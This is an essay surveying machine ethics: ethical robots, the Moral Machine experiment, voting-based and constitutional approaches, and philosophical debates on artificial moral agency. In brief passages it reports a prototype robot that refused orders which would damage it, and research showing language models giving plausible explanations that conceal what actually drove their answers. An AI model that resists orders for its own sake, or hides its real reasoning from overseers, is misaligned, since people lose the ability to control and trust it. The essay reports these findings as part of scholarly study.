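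Anderson and Anderson argued that machines should stay out of matters on which ethicists disagree, and said they had chosen medicine partly because its ethicists agree more than most. Their later system, GenEth, extended the method to other dilemmas, and they tested it by asking five ethicists whether they would have made the same choices. Agreement ranged from 75 to 100 per cent across areas. It was lowest on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma with which Anderson and Anderson had begun. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who worked on the Navy-funded project at Tufts, objected that such tests check a machine's answers and ignore its reasoning.

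### A robot that simulates what happens next

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine, instead of relying on scores from an ethicist. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each move the robot could make and rates the danger to both of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it is safe (0) but the person falls in (10). If it drives straight on, both fall in (10 and 10). If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which is mildly dangerous for both (4 and 4) but keeps the person out of the hole.

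The robot then uses a short rule to choose between the moves. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move that is least dangerous for the person, which here means turning right. Winfield and his colleagues noticed that this rule resembles Asimov's law against harming people or letting them come to harm.

They tested the rule with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Another e-puck stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. Overhead tracking gave the ethical robot every robot's position. Its simulator ran on a laptop and could test about 30 possible moves twice a second, simulating ten seconds ahead for each.

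When the ethical robot was alone, it steered around the hole in every run. When a second e-puck, standing in for a person, headed for the hole, the ethical robot drove across to intercept it in every run, and the second e-puck swerved to avoid a collision and so missed the hole. The team then put two of these stand-ins in danger at about the same time and ran the trial 33 times.

| Outcome with two in danger | Runs | Share |
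|---|---|---|
| Rescued one | 16 | 48% |
| Rescued both | 3 | 9% |
| Rescued neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot had enough time to save one of the two e-pucks, but 14 times it saved neither. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) attributed these failures to "dithering". The robot would set off towards one e-puck, detect the danger to the other, turn towards that one instead, and lose so much time that both fell in. The simulator started afresh every half-second, and nothing in the program committed the robot to a rescue it had begun.

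Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties. He thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose such a rule, and he wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. But the robot only needed to pick one person to save and carry on, without a theory of whose life matters more. Asimov had already described this solution in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces two equal harms chooses at random and then sticks to its choice.

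The experiment showed that a cheap robot can predict harm to others and act on the prediction in real time. It did not show that a robot could recognise danger by itself, since the team told it where the hole was. Winfield also did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper pointed out that he had assumed a consequentialist approach, which judges actions by their results. Since almost every moral theory gives some weight to results, she thought he could fairly say that the robot attended to "one kind of moral consideration". Winfield chose this approach for a practical reason. He wrote in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that a simulation can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

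By 2019 Winfield, Michael and colleagues could list only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including these two. In a third, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to decide whether to hit back when attacked. A fourth robot refused orders that would have damaged it. The fifth listened to conversations between patients and their carers, and could warn that a patient had once reacted badly to a medicine. All five were laboratory prototypes, and Winfield and his co-editors knew of no robot in everyday use that reasoned explicitly about ethics.

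### Forty million decisions about car crashes

In 2016 Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab opened a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not stop in time, and somebody would die whether it stayed on course or swerved. Each visitor judged 13 of these dilemmas, which varied in nine respects: humans or pets, many or few, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status, pedestrians crossing legally or illegally, passengers or pedestrians, and staying on course or swerving. Because the site combined these features at random, the team could work out how much each one affected visitors' judgments.

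"The Moral Machine experiment", which *Nature* published in 2018, analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A young person's chance of being saved was 49 percentage points higher than an old person's. Participants also tended to favour people of high status and pedestrians who were obeying the law. They only slightly preferred staying on course to swerving.

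The team compared 130 countries and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in more individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives. Those in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured the rich over the poor more strongly.

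Critics questioned what these answers measured. The visitors were volunteers, and those who filled in a survey about themselves were mostly young, male and college-educated. If a dilemma set an old man against a young woman, visitors had to choose whom to save and could not say that the car should ignore age and sex. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people that option in a study published in 2020, and most of them wanted the car to treat people equally. Much of the apparent preference for the young or the rich may therefore show only how people break a tie when forced to choose.

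Researchers also disagreed about whether such dilemmas matter to car makers. Winfield, Michael and colleagues argued that no car could reliably recognise one in traffic, let alone resolve it, and that the dilemmas should not influence the design of cars. Three members of the Moral Machine team, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, replied in effect that the dilemma is statistical. When a car passes a cyclist, its software determines how much room to leave, and leaving more may bring the car closer to a lorry in the next lane. No single manoeuvre makes a death certain, but over millions of journeys the setting affects how many cyclists and how many passengers die. This is a good reason to think about how cars distribute risk, but a weaker one to ask whether a doctor should outlive a homeless man, since cars don't need to distinguish between them.

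### From answers to votes

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, several of them from the Moral Machine team, used data from that project's website to build a system that makes ethical decisions. They argued that since nobody has established the correct ethical principles, a machine could approximate what society would choose. "A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" (2018) describes the system, which they built from about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people.

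The system describes each possible outcome by a list of numbers, *x*, for features such as how many children would die and whether they were crossing legally. From each voter's answers it estimates a list of weights, *β*, which shows how much that voter cares about each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the voter's score for that outcome, *β* · *x*. The system then averages all the voters' weights. In a new dilemma it picks the outcome that scores highest under the average weights, so it doesn't need to hold a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their statistical assumptions, a wide range of standard voting rules would pick the same outcome.

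The mathematics shows that the system combines preferences consistently, but not that the preferences are good. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of slavery, which large parts of the world considered acceptable until about 150 years ago. A voting system trained on opinions from that time would have treated it as acceptable. Somebody must also decide whose opinions to count, how to collect them and how to combine them. Voters cannot settle these questions by voting, because any vote requires answers to them first.

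Defenders of voting can reply that democracies settle moral disputes by vote all the time, and that the public has more right to decide than a car company's engineers. But democracies also put some matters beyond the reach of a majority. In 2017, for example, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry ruled that a car facing an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. This rule forbids a car to act on one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data.

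### What the 2020 survey found

Tolmeijer and colleagues wanted to know how typical such systems were. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, and kept 37 of about 700 results. They then followed up references and other work by the same authors until they found nothing new, which brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines. They included only papers mainly about ethical behaviour, and excluded purely theoretical work and simulations in which ethics merely evolves. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theories, and the team sent a draft to 45 authors to check. Eighteen replied, and the team changed its classification of four papers.

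About half of the systems used a single type of ethical theory. Fifteen followed rules or duties, nine judged actions by their consequences, and two worked from the details of particular cases without general principles. Roughly another quarter combined theories, and half of these gave duties priority over consequences. Some of these labels are not obvious. For example, the survey classifies the voting system as duty-based, although the system learned its weights from the public's preferences.

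No system relied on virtue ethics alone, and only one combined it with another approach. Virtue ethics judges an action by whether it expresses good character traits, such as honesty or courage. An engineer can write "do not lie" as a rule, but an honest person also knows when silence would mislead and when a blunt truth would be cruel. Virtues are also hard to test for, because someone may tell the truth only out of fear of being caught lying.

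The testing was poor. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest compared the machine's output with the law or with the views of experts or ordinary people, and the others used formal proofs. A proof can guarantee that a program obeys its specification, but not that the specification is ethical. The Andersons and Winfield were among the more careful builders by this standard, although their tests were limited.

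Few researchers published their code, so others could rarely repeat an experiment or build on it. Only about a quarter of the machines could process their input automatically. For the others, as with MedEthEx, a person first had to turn the situation into a form the program could use. Just over a third gave any explanation of their output, although the Andersons had thought people would not accept ethical machines without explanations.

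Machine ethics had no shared benchmarks for comparing systems. Programs that recognise animals in photographs can be tested on the same pictures and their mistakes counted, but MedEthEx and Winfield's robot had no task in common. Tolmeijer and colleagues considered three possible standards for a right answer and found problems with each. Public opinion may be wrong, experts disagree, and most lies are legal. They still thought the difficulty was manageable, because everyday work rarely involves dilemmas like the trolley problem and people mostly agree about ordinary decency. They recommended that experts in each area, such as nursing, collect typical cases with agreed answers.

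### From written rules to trained models

Machine-learning researchers soon produced shared tests, but for language models instead of robots. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Crowd workers judged the examples, and the team discarded those on which the workers disagreed, which made scoring possible but left out the contested cases. The following year the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. It did well on its own test questions, but users found that it would approve of genocide if told that this made everybody happy.

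Training general-purpose assistants to behave well was the approach that lasted. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced "constitutional AI", in which developers write principles in ordinary language. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, and the developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. People still write the principles, but no programmer has to translate "avoid harm" into numbers from −2 to +2, because the model applies what it has learned about harm from an enormous amount of text.

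In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions, based on consequences, Kantian duties, Aristotelian virtues, and deference to human authority. They used each one to train copies of Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. For some copies, the safety examples were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. Even these copies became significantly better at handling other kinds of harmful request, including kinds the team had removed from the training data. They also tended to express the moral outlook of their constitution.

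This is encouraging because machine ethicists had long worried about situations that a designer did not foresee. The choice of theory still mattered, though. The four constitutions ranked differently on safety after broad training than after narrow training, so a theory that does best on familiar requests may not do best on unfamiliar ones. The team measured moral outlook by asking the models whether they would say things like "I aim to live my life striving to develop my virtues", but a model can agree with that sentence and still treat a patient badly.

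Anthropic's practice has also moved towards character. The constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models relies mostly on good values and judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Voting returned in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the results. Voting on principles seems better than voting on which pedestrian should die, because people can consider reasons and need not choose between victims. But a majority can also be wrong about principles, and 1,000 Americans cannot represent users in other countries.

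Some researchers still want a machine whose moral rules people can read. Dargasz's master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), starts from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. She argues that simply rewarding good results implicitly commits the machine to consequentialism. Her simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the river and others may already have fallen in. A separate module holds rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and ranks them in case they conflict. If the robot goes past a drowning person, it receives feedback from a "moral judge" that it had a reason to stop, and the module adds the rule. Other parts of the program then make the robot follow the rules.

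Dargasz's prototype learned such rules and acted on them. This is close to the Andersons' work, in which a robot also learns how to carry out its duties. Both approaches have the weakness that the machine's morals can be no better than the judge's, and in Dargasz's experiments the judge was itself a set of rules that she had programmed. She suggests that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it has learned to put rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning, though many ethicists would say that it has learned the wrong priority.

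The Andersons' MedEthEx could handle only one dilemma, but it displayed the rule it used. Language models can justify almost any answer fluently, which the Andersons' programs could not, but the justification may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

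## Can a machine be a moral agent?

MedEthEx applied a moral rule and Winfield's robot acted to prevent harm, but neither had to be capable of doing wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could have that capacity, mainly because they disagree about what a moral agent needs. Some require the consciousness and free will that Moor reserved for full ethical agents. Others think much less is enough, and still others think people should stop asking whether machines can be moral agents.

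A single case makes the positions easier to compare. Suppose a spam filter learns from the messages its user keeps and deletes. A hospital writes to her from an unfamiliar address to say that her scan needs urgent follow-up. The filter deletes the message before she sees it, and her treatment starts three months late. The filter clearly caused harm, but it is less clear whether it did anything morally wrong.

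### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, gave the best-known argument for counting programs like this filter as moral agents. They start from the claim that whether something is an agent depends on a "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. A collector, a mechanic and an insurer may each describe the same car correctly while attending to different things about it. At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

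- Interactivity: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside event directly causing the change.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Their worked example is Menace, a device that the British computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for legal moves. The operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes the matching move. If Menace loses the game, the operator leaves out the beads taken. For each bead taken, the operator puts two of the same colour back in its box after a tie, or four after a win.

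Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, so Menace plays red half the time. If it plays red and loses, one red bead and two blue ones remain, and the chance of red falls to a third. If it plays red and wins, the box holds five red beads and two blue ones, and the chance rises to about 71 per cent. Over enough games, these changes lead Menace to stop losing.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see.

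| What the observer watches | Interactive and autonomous? | Adaptive? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Yes | No: one game cannot reveal any change in how it plays | No |
| A long series of games | Yes | Yes: its play improves with experience | Yes |
| The games and the contents of the boxes | Yes | No: the beads are part of its state, and a fixed rule updates them | No |

For Floridi and Sanders, whether a spam filter is an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. A user who sees only her incoming and filtered mail can watch the filter learn, so at her level it is an agent. An engineer who reads the code finds a fixed procedure for updating some numbers, so at the engineer's level it is not. They deny that this makes agency arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others, and they think the user's level is appropriate for commercial software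 whose code the buyer cannot inspect.

Floridi and Sanders's account has two awkward implications. A company could turn its product from a tool into an agent by hiding the code. And if neuroscientists could one day describe a brain as completely as an engineer can describe a filter, people would stop being agents at that level of description. Floridi and Sanders could accept these implications, but then calling something an agent would mean less than most people assume.

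### Causing evil without being to blame

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, each looking after a hospital patient. Both respond to the patient's condition, choose between treatments and learn from past successes and failures. H kills its patient, and W cures its patient. One agent is a human being and the other is a program, but nothing in the description shows which is which. Anyone who counts the human as a moral agent must therefore count the program too, or identify a relevant difference that the description omits.

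They consider four things it might leave out, including goals, intentions and freedom. Programs can have goals, so adding goals to the description would not separate H from W. Intentions don't help identify moral agents, because nobody can look directly into another's mind. They think an agent is free enough if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and they believe an adaptive program meets this test.

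They take the fourth candidate, responsibility, most seriously. They agree that blaming a program would be ridiculous, but point out that people often recognise a source of good or evil without blaming or crediting it. Parents correct a small child who is not yet responsible for what she does. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although for the dog it is a game. Oedipus killed his father despite doing his best to avoid it.

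Floridi and Sanders call a program that causes harm, such as a spam filter, "accountable" but not "responsible". They use "accountable" to mean only that the harm came from the program. This is a much weaker sense than owing an explanation to a forum, which a spam filter could not give. Calling the program accountable is useful in practice because people can repair, isolate or delete it even if they cannot find anyone at fault among the many programmers, managers and suppliers who contributed to it.

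They also suggest a way to judge whether a program is good or evil. People choose a measure and a tolerance, and the program is good as long as it stays within the tolerance. For a spam filter, the measure could be the share of messages it misfiles. If the tolerance is 1 per cent and the filter misfiles 12 messages out of 2,000, its error rate is 0.6 per cent and it counts as morally good, even if one of the 12 was an urgent message from a hospital. A better measure would give urgent messages more weight, but people would have to choose the weights, so they would still be making all the moral judgements.

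Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used the same method to highlight differences between people and computers. They considered a program that rewrites itself until nobody can recognise the designer's original intentions in it. Such a program might satisfy the three conditions, but they thought its designer would remain responsible, because the limits the designer set still influence how it changes.

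### Free choice, understanding and consciousness

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, defended what he took to be the standard view, that a moral agent is a being we can properly hold to account for its behaviour, including by praising or blaming it. On this view, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules well enough to apply them correctly in clear cases.

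To choose freely, a being must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he does not freely choose what he does next. To understand moral rules, an agent needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and has to grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to deserve it. It also has to notice which facts make a principle apply, for example that the gun it is pointing at someone's head is loaded.

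Consciousness is not one of these conditions, but Himma adds the premise that each of the capacities presupposes conscious experience. His clearest argument is that it is irrational to praise or punish something that cannot feel pride or shame. On his view, machines can be moral agents if they can be conscious, and *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) points out that he thought a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious.

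On Himma's view, the spam filter is not a moral agent. It has no concept of a hospital, let alone of harm, and it deleted the letter because the wording resembled junk. Most people would agree, but the case does not test his most disputed premise, that understanding requires consciousness, because the filter understands nothing whether or not that premise is true.

People recognise consciousness in each other by what others say and do, so Floridi and Sanders think that a usable test of moral agency should rely on the same evidence. In 2010, the philosopher Linda Johansson proposed a compromise. She said that moral agency may well require mental states, but that people should treat anything that shows the usual outward signs *as if* it had them. However, people also know that other people have bodies and brains like their own, which gives them evidence beyond behaviour. A machine built to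 copy the outward signs of shame would display them whether or not it felt shame, so those signs would be weaker evidence of feeling in a machine than in a person.

Part of this dispute is about words. Himma could agree that the filter was the source of the harm, and Floridi and Sanders agree that nobody should blame it. They still disagree about whether moral evaluation without blame has any point. The example of the small child suggests that it does, although parents correct a child partly because they expect her to become responsible later.

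### The landmine and the child

Deborah Johnson, one of the founders of computer ethics, thought both sides had missed something. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argued that computers are not moral agents but are "moral entities", and that it is a mistake to treat them as morally neutral. The Andersons included the paper in their 2011 collection.

Johnson begins with five conditions for an action. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent does something outwardly, the internal state causes this behaviour, the behaviour has an effect, and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Computers can meet all of these conditions except the first. When a filter deletes a letter and this harms a patient, for example, something inside the filter caused the deletion. But Johnson holds that computers have no mental states, and that even if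 we called their internal states mental, none would be a freely formed intention.

Johnson illustrates the role of intention with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each has a gun within reach, but only John forms an intention to shoot her, and he does. Johnson attributes this intention to his freedom, which she admits is "somewhat mysterious". Some programs behave unpredictably too, but she says we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability is anything like human freedom. This is a good reason to be unsure whether computers can be moral agents, but it does not support her conclusion that they never can be.

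Johnson's case for calling computers moral entities is stronger. Unlike a falling rock, a computer behaves as it does because somebody designed it to respond in certain ways and somebody else put it to use. She gives the example of a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the purposes of the designer and of the soldiers who laid the mine explain why it was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants worms in them and learns the best way in, so that eventually neither its designer nor its user knows quite how it works. Johnson thinks this changes nothing important, because the program learns in the way people built it to learn, and people who release a program they cannot predict are taking a risk.

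Applied to the spam filter, this approach focuses on the engineer who let the filter delete suspicious messages instead of setting them aside, and on the user who switched it on. It therefore identifies the decision that made an ordinary sorting error so harmful, whereas the filter would have counted as good under Floridi and Sanders's threshold.

Some of Johnson's critics reply that people are products of other people too. The philosopher Thomas Powers compared a program's code with the genes and upbringing that parents give a child. If being shaped by others ruled out moral agency, no human would qualify. Johnson's defenders could answer that parents do not make a child to perform a function, and that children often grow up to reject what their parents taught them. But the ability to reject one's upbringing is a trait of the finished being, and a machine might one day have it. The fact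 that people designed a machine therefore cannot settle whether it is a moral agent.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. They offered two. The philosopher John Danaher set out the first in a post on his blog. As Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, reconstructs it, the argument runs:

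1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be written down as a set of rules.
2. Moral judgement cannot be written down as a set of rules.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mainly defended the second premise. They cited John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases, and Jonathan Dancy, who thinks good moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all. Danaher found the second premise plausible but uncertain, and thought they had taken the first too much for granted. A machine-learning program can learn patterns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules.

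Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another objection, which applies even to a machine that always does what morality requires. They argue that such a machine would still not act *for* moral reasons, because acting for a reason involves an attitude, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of what one does, and they think computers have no such attitudes. They compare the machine with two soldiers who never break the laws of war. One is a sociopath who is unmoved by the deaths he causes. The other is a racist who kills only legitimate targets but is glad to do it because of their race. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. Many just war theorists can explain this unease, because they hold that people who kill in war must do so with the right intention. Purves and his colleagues think similar unease is appropriate for a weapon that acts for no moral reasons at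 all.

They say that this reason against autonomous weapons can be outweighed, for instance if the weapons make far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, the machine would hit 15 fewer wrong targets, which is a lot to give up for the soldier's better reasons. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, adds that real soldiers do not reliably meet this ideal. He would prefer a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one.

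The comparison with the two soldiers has another weakness. Both men are disturbing because they can act for reasons but have the wrong ones, or fail to respond to the right ones. Like an autonomous weapon, a landmine has no reasons, yet nobody accuses it of killing from a bad motive. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike an ordinary landmine, chooses whom to kill. But if choosing requires reasons, the weapon does not choose. If it does not require them, they need to explain why choosing without reasons makes the weapon worse than a landmine.

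The spam filter had no moral reason for deleting the hospital's letter, and it has none when it correctly deletes an advertisement, but hardly anyone would object to spam filters on those grounds. A secretary who threw the letter away out of spite would wrong the patient in a way the filter could not. The absence of moral reasons seems to matter most in decisions where people think somebody owes them consideration, and killing is the clearest example.

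### How people treat machines

All these arguments start from the properties a machine must have. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel thought this was the wrong place to start. In a journal issue on machine morality that Gunkel and Bryson edited, Coeckelbergh (2014) criticised what he called the standard approach to moral standing, in which anything with a certain property, such as consciousness, has moral standing, and a machine is judged by whether it has that property. But people cannot agree which property matters, and they have no sure way of detecting it in another mind. The approach also fails to explain why someone convinced that a robot is only a machine may still hesitate to hit it. Coeckelbergh proposed a relational approach, based on how moral standing develops in the ways people talk about machines, live with them and act towards them.

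In *The Machine Question* (2012), which shares its title with the Birmingham symposium, Gunkel discusses machines first as moral agents and then as moral patients. He argues that people in both debates repeat an old habit of deciding who counts morally by how much they resemble us. He draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we encounter others and must respond to them before we know what they are. Gunkel wants people to question how they decide who counts and who gets to decide, but he does not conclude that machines are moral agents.

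People do form such attachments. In 2013 Julie Carpenter reported on her interviews with 23 members of American military bomb-disposal teams. Some gave their robots names and felt sad or angry when one was destroyed. They knew the robots were tools and kept sending them towards bombs.

The most serious objection to the relational view is that whole societies can treat others wrongly. Law and custom supported slave owners in treating people as property, but the people they enslaved still had full moral standing. Torrance (2014) defends a realist alternative, which holds that whether a being is conscious and can suffer is an objective matter that scientists can investigate. Defenders of the relational view can reply that slave owners appealed to properties too, when they claimed that the people they owned were less rational. They did, but they were wrong about the facts, and a realist can say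 this more easily than someone who thinks that standing comes from relationships.

The objection is at least as strong for agency. If the makers of the spam filter gave it a name and a friendly voice and programmed it to apologise, users might start to forgive its mistakes, although it would sort their mail exactly as before. A company could make its software seem more like a moral agent by redesigning the interface, and might have a good commercial reason to if customers then directed their anger at the software instead of the company. The relational view explains well how people come to see machines as moral agents or patients, but it is much less helpful in deciding when they are right to do so.

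### Changing the question

Behdadi and Munthe, philosophers at the University of Gothenburg, concluded in 2020 that the debate was confused and of little practical use. Its participants meant different things by "moral agent". Some thought a machine could be an agent without being responsible and others thought the reverse, so many of their disagreements were only apparent. Behdadi and Munthe also noted that most of the capacities usually required for moral agency, such as rationality and self-control, could be understood as dispositions to behave in certain ways. Consciousness therefore mattered less to the debate than its participants assumed.

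In "A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency" (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed that philosophers stop looking for the necessary conditions of moral agency and ask instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume it, such as holding one another responsible. They thought this debate did not need the term "moral agent". They discussed several models, including Sven Nyholm's suggestion that people share agency with the machines they work with, and John Sullins's comparison of robots with working dogs. For very advanced machines, they preferred the example of children, to whom adults give more responsibility as they grow up.

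The makers of a spam filter have to decide whether it may delete messages or only set them aside, whether it should warn the user about doubtful ones, and how much it should learn from a single click on "not spam". They can answer these questions without deciding whether the filter is a moral agent.

Behdadi and Munthe's proposal works less well for blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots are bound to make mistakes, so it would be useful if they could interpret people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately. If the purpose of blame is to improve the robot's future behaviour, it does not matter whether the robot feels ashamed. But many people also think that wrongdoers *deserve* blame, and deciding whether a robot could deserve it means returning to Himma's question. Behdadi and Munthe allow for this, since they expect the old arguments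 to reappear as reasons for or against including machines in particular practices. Their proposal still lets people settle many practical matters before they answer Himma's question.

Behdadi and Munthe also identified what they called a demarcation problem. A rule for who can take part may be unable to include every human being who belongs without also admitting machines that do not. For example, requiring the ability to reason about moral principles excludes many people with severe intellectual disabilities, but if the rule requires only the ability to change in response to correction, a spam filter qualifies. They left this problem open.

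They suggested that people include doubtful cases, because it is worse to exclude a real moral agent than to include something that is not one. This seems less cautious than it sounds, because customers who treat the filter as the wrongdoer may ask less of the company that sold it.

### What language models add

Suppose the patient replaces her spam filter with an assistant built on a large language model. It mistakes the hospital's letter for a copy of an old appointment notice and archives it. When she finds out, the assistant explains the error and apologises. This looks much more like the behaviour of a moral agent, but it affects some of the arguments more than others.

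For Floridi and Sanders, the assistant is like Menace, though more impressive. Someone watching a conversation sees the assistant adapt to what the user tells it, while someone who can inspect its weights, the numbers that developers set by training it, finds that they don't change during the conversation. Whether the assistant is adaptive still depends on the level of abstraction, so language models add a new example on this point but not a new argument.

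A machine no longer needs a complete set of moral rules to give sensible answers in unfamiliar cases. The short constitutions that Del Pinal and colleagues used, for example, also improved their models' handling of harmful requests that the training had left out. McDowell may still be right that no code captures good moral judgement.

Giving sensible answers may not be enough to make a machine a moral agent. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model might perform well only by imitating moral reasoning in its training data. This is close to the worry that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had about weapons, but researchers can now test part of it by changing details that should make no moral difference.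 In 2025, Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg gave language models dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website and found that the models often reversed their choice when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

A label is not a moral reason, so these models were not responding reliably to moral reasons, though they may still respond to them sometimes. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements, but this is not generally taken as evidence that philosophers lack moral agency.

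Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini addressed a different premise in "AI Wellbeing" (2025). They argued that, according to leading theories of belief and desire, some language agents already have both. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to form plans, remember past events and act. If they are right, Johnson was wrong to say that machines cannot have such states, and so were Purves and his colleagues. Their argument depends on theories that define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour. Philosophers held such theories long before language models existed, but there are now real machines to apply them to. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that a belief must be conscious.

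The philosopher Jen Semler challenges the need for consciousness in "Moral Agency Without Consciousness". According to MINT Lab's summary of the paper, she considers four capacities central to moral agency: action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have all four without being conscious. Her argument answers Himma's premise, but it doesn't rely on any discovery about language models, so it would have been equally good in 2009. It also leaves open whether any existing system has the four capacities.

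Moral understanding is the hardest of the four to separate from consciousness, because a being that has never felt anything arguably cannot understand what is wrong with cruelty. People born without the ability to feel physical pain do understand it, so a person doesn't need to have had the same experience as the victim. But these people have felt fear, grief and humiliation, so their example does not show that a being with no experiences at all could understand cruelty.

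The argument about freedom has changed least. Sceptics say that today's systems pursue objectives that people gave them and cannot critically examine those objectives for themselves. This is close to Johnson's point about programs that learn as they were built to learn, and opponents can still reply with the comparison to a child's upbringing. A language model can write a thoughtful criticism of its own values when asked, but whether this has any lasting effect on those values usually depends on its developers, who decide what to train it on next.

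## Should machines be given moral reasoning at all?

A company can build a machine that weighs moral considerations without first settling whether the machine is a moral agent. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building such machines and rejected all of them. They objected to robots that reason morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and that do more than keep people safe. They called for a moratorium on selling these robots and said the burden of proof now lay with machine ethicists.

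Eight co-authors took up the challenge the following year in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which goes through the reasons in turn and gives their separate replies. They included both Andersons and Alan Winfield, and disagreed with one another so often that the critics won some points outright.

### Inevitability and complexity

Wallach called robots with moral decision-making a technological necessity, and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts argued that any everyday situation can become a moral one if a robot might cause harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that a kettle connected to the internet would then need moral reasoning too, since hackers could use it to steal personal data. They also distinguished being in a moral situation from having a moral role. Software called Corti listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when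 a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. A life may depend on the software, but the operator still decides what to do.

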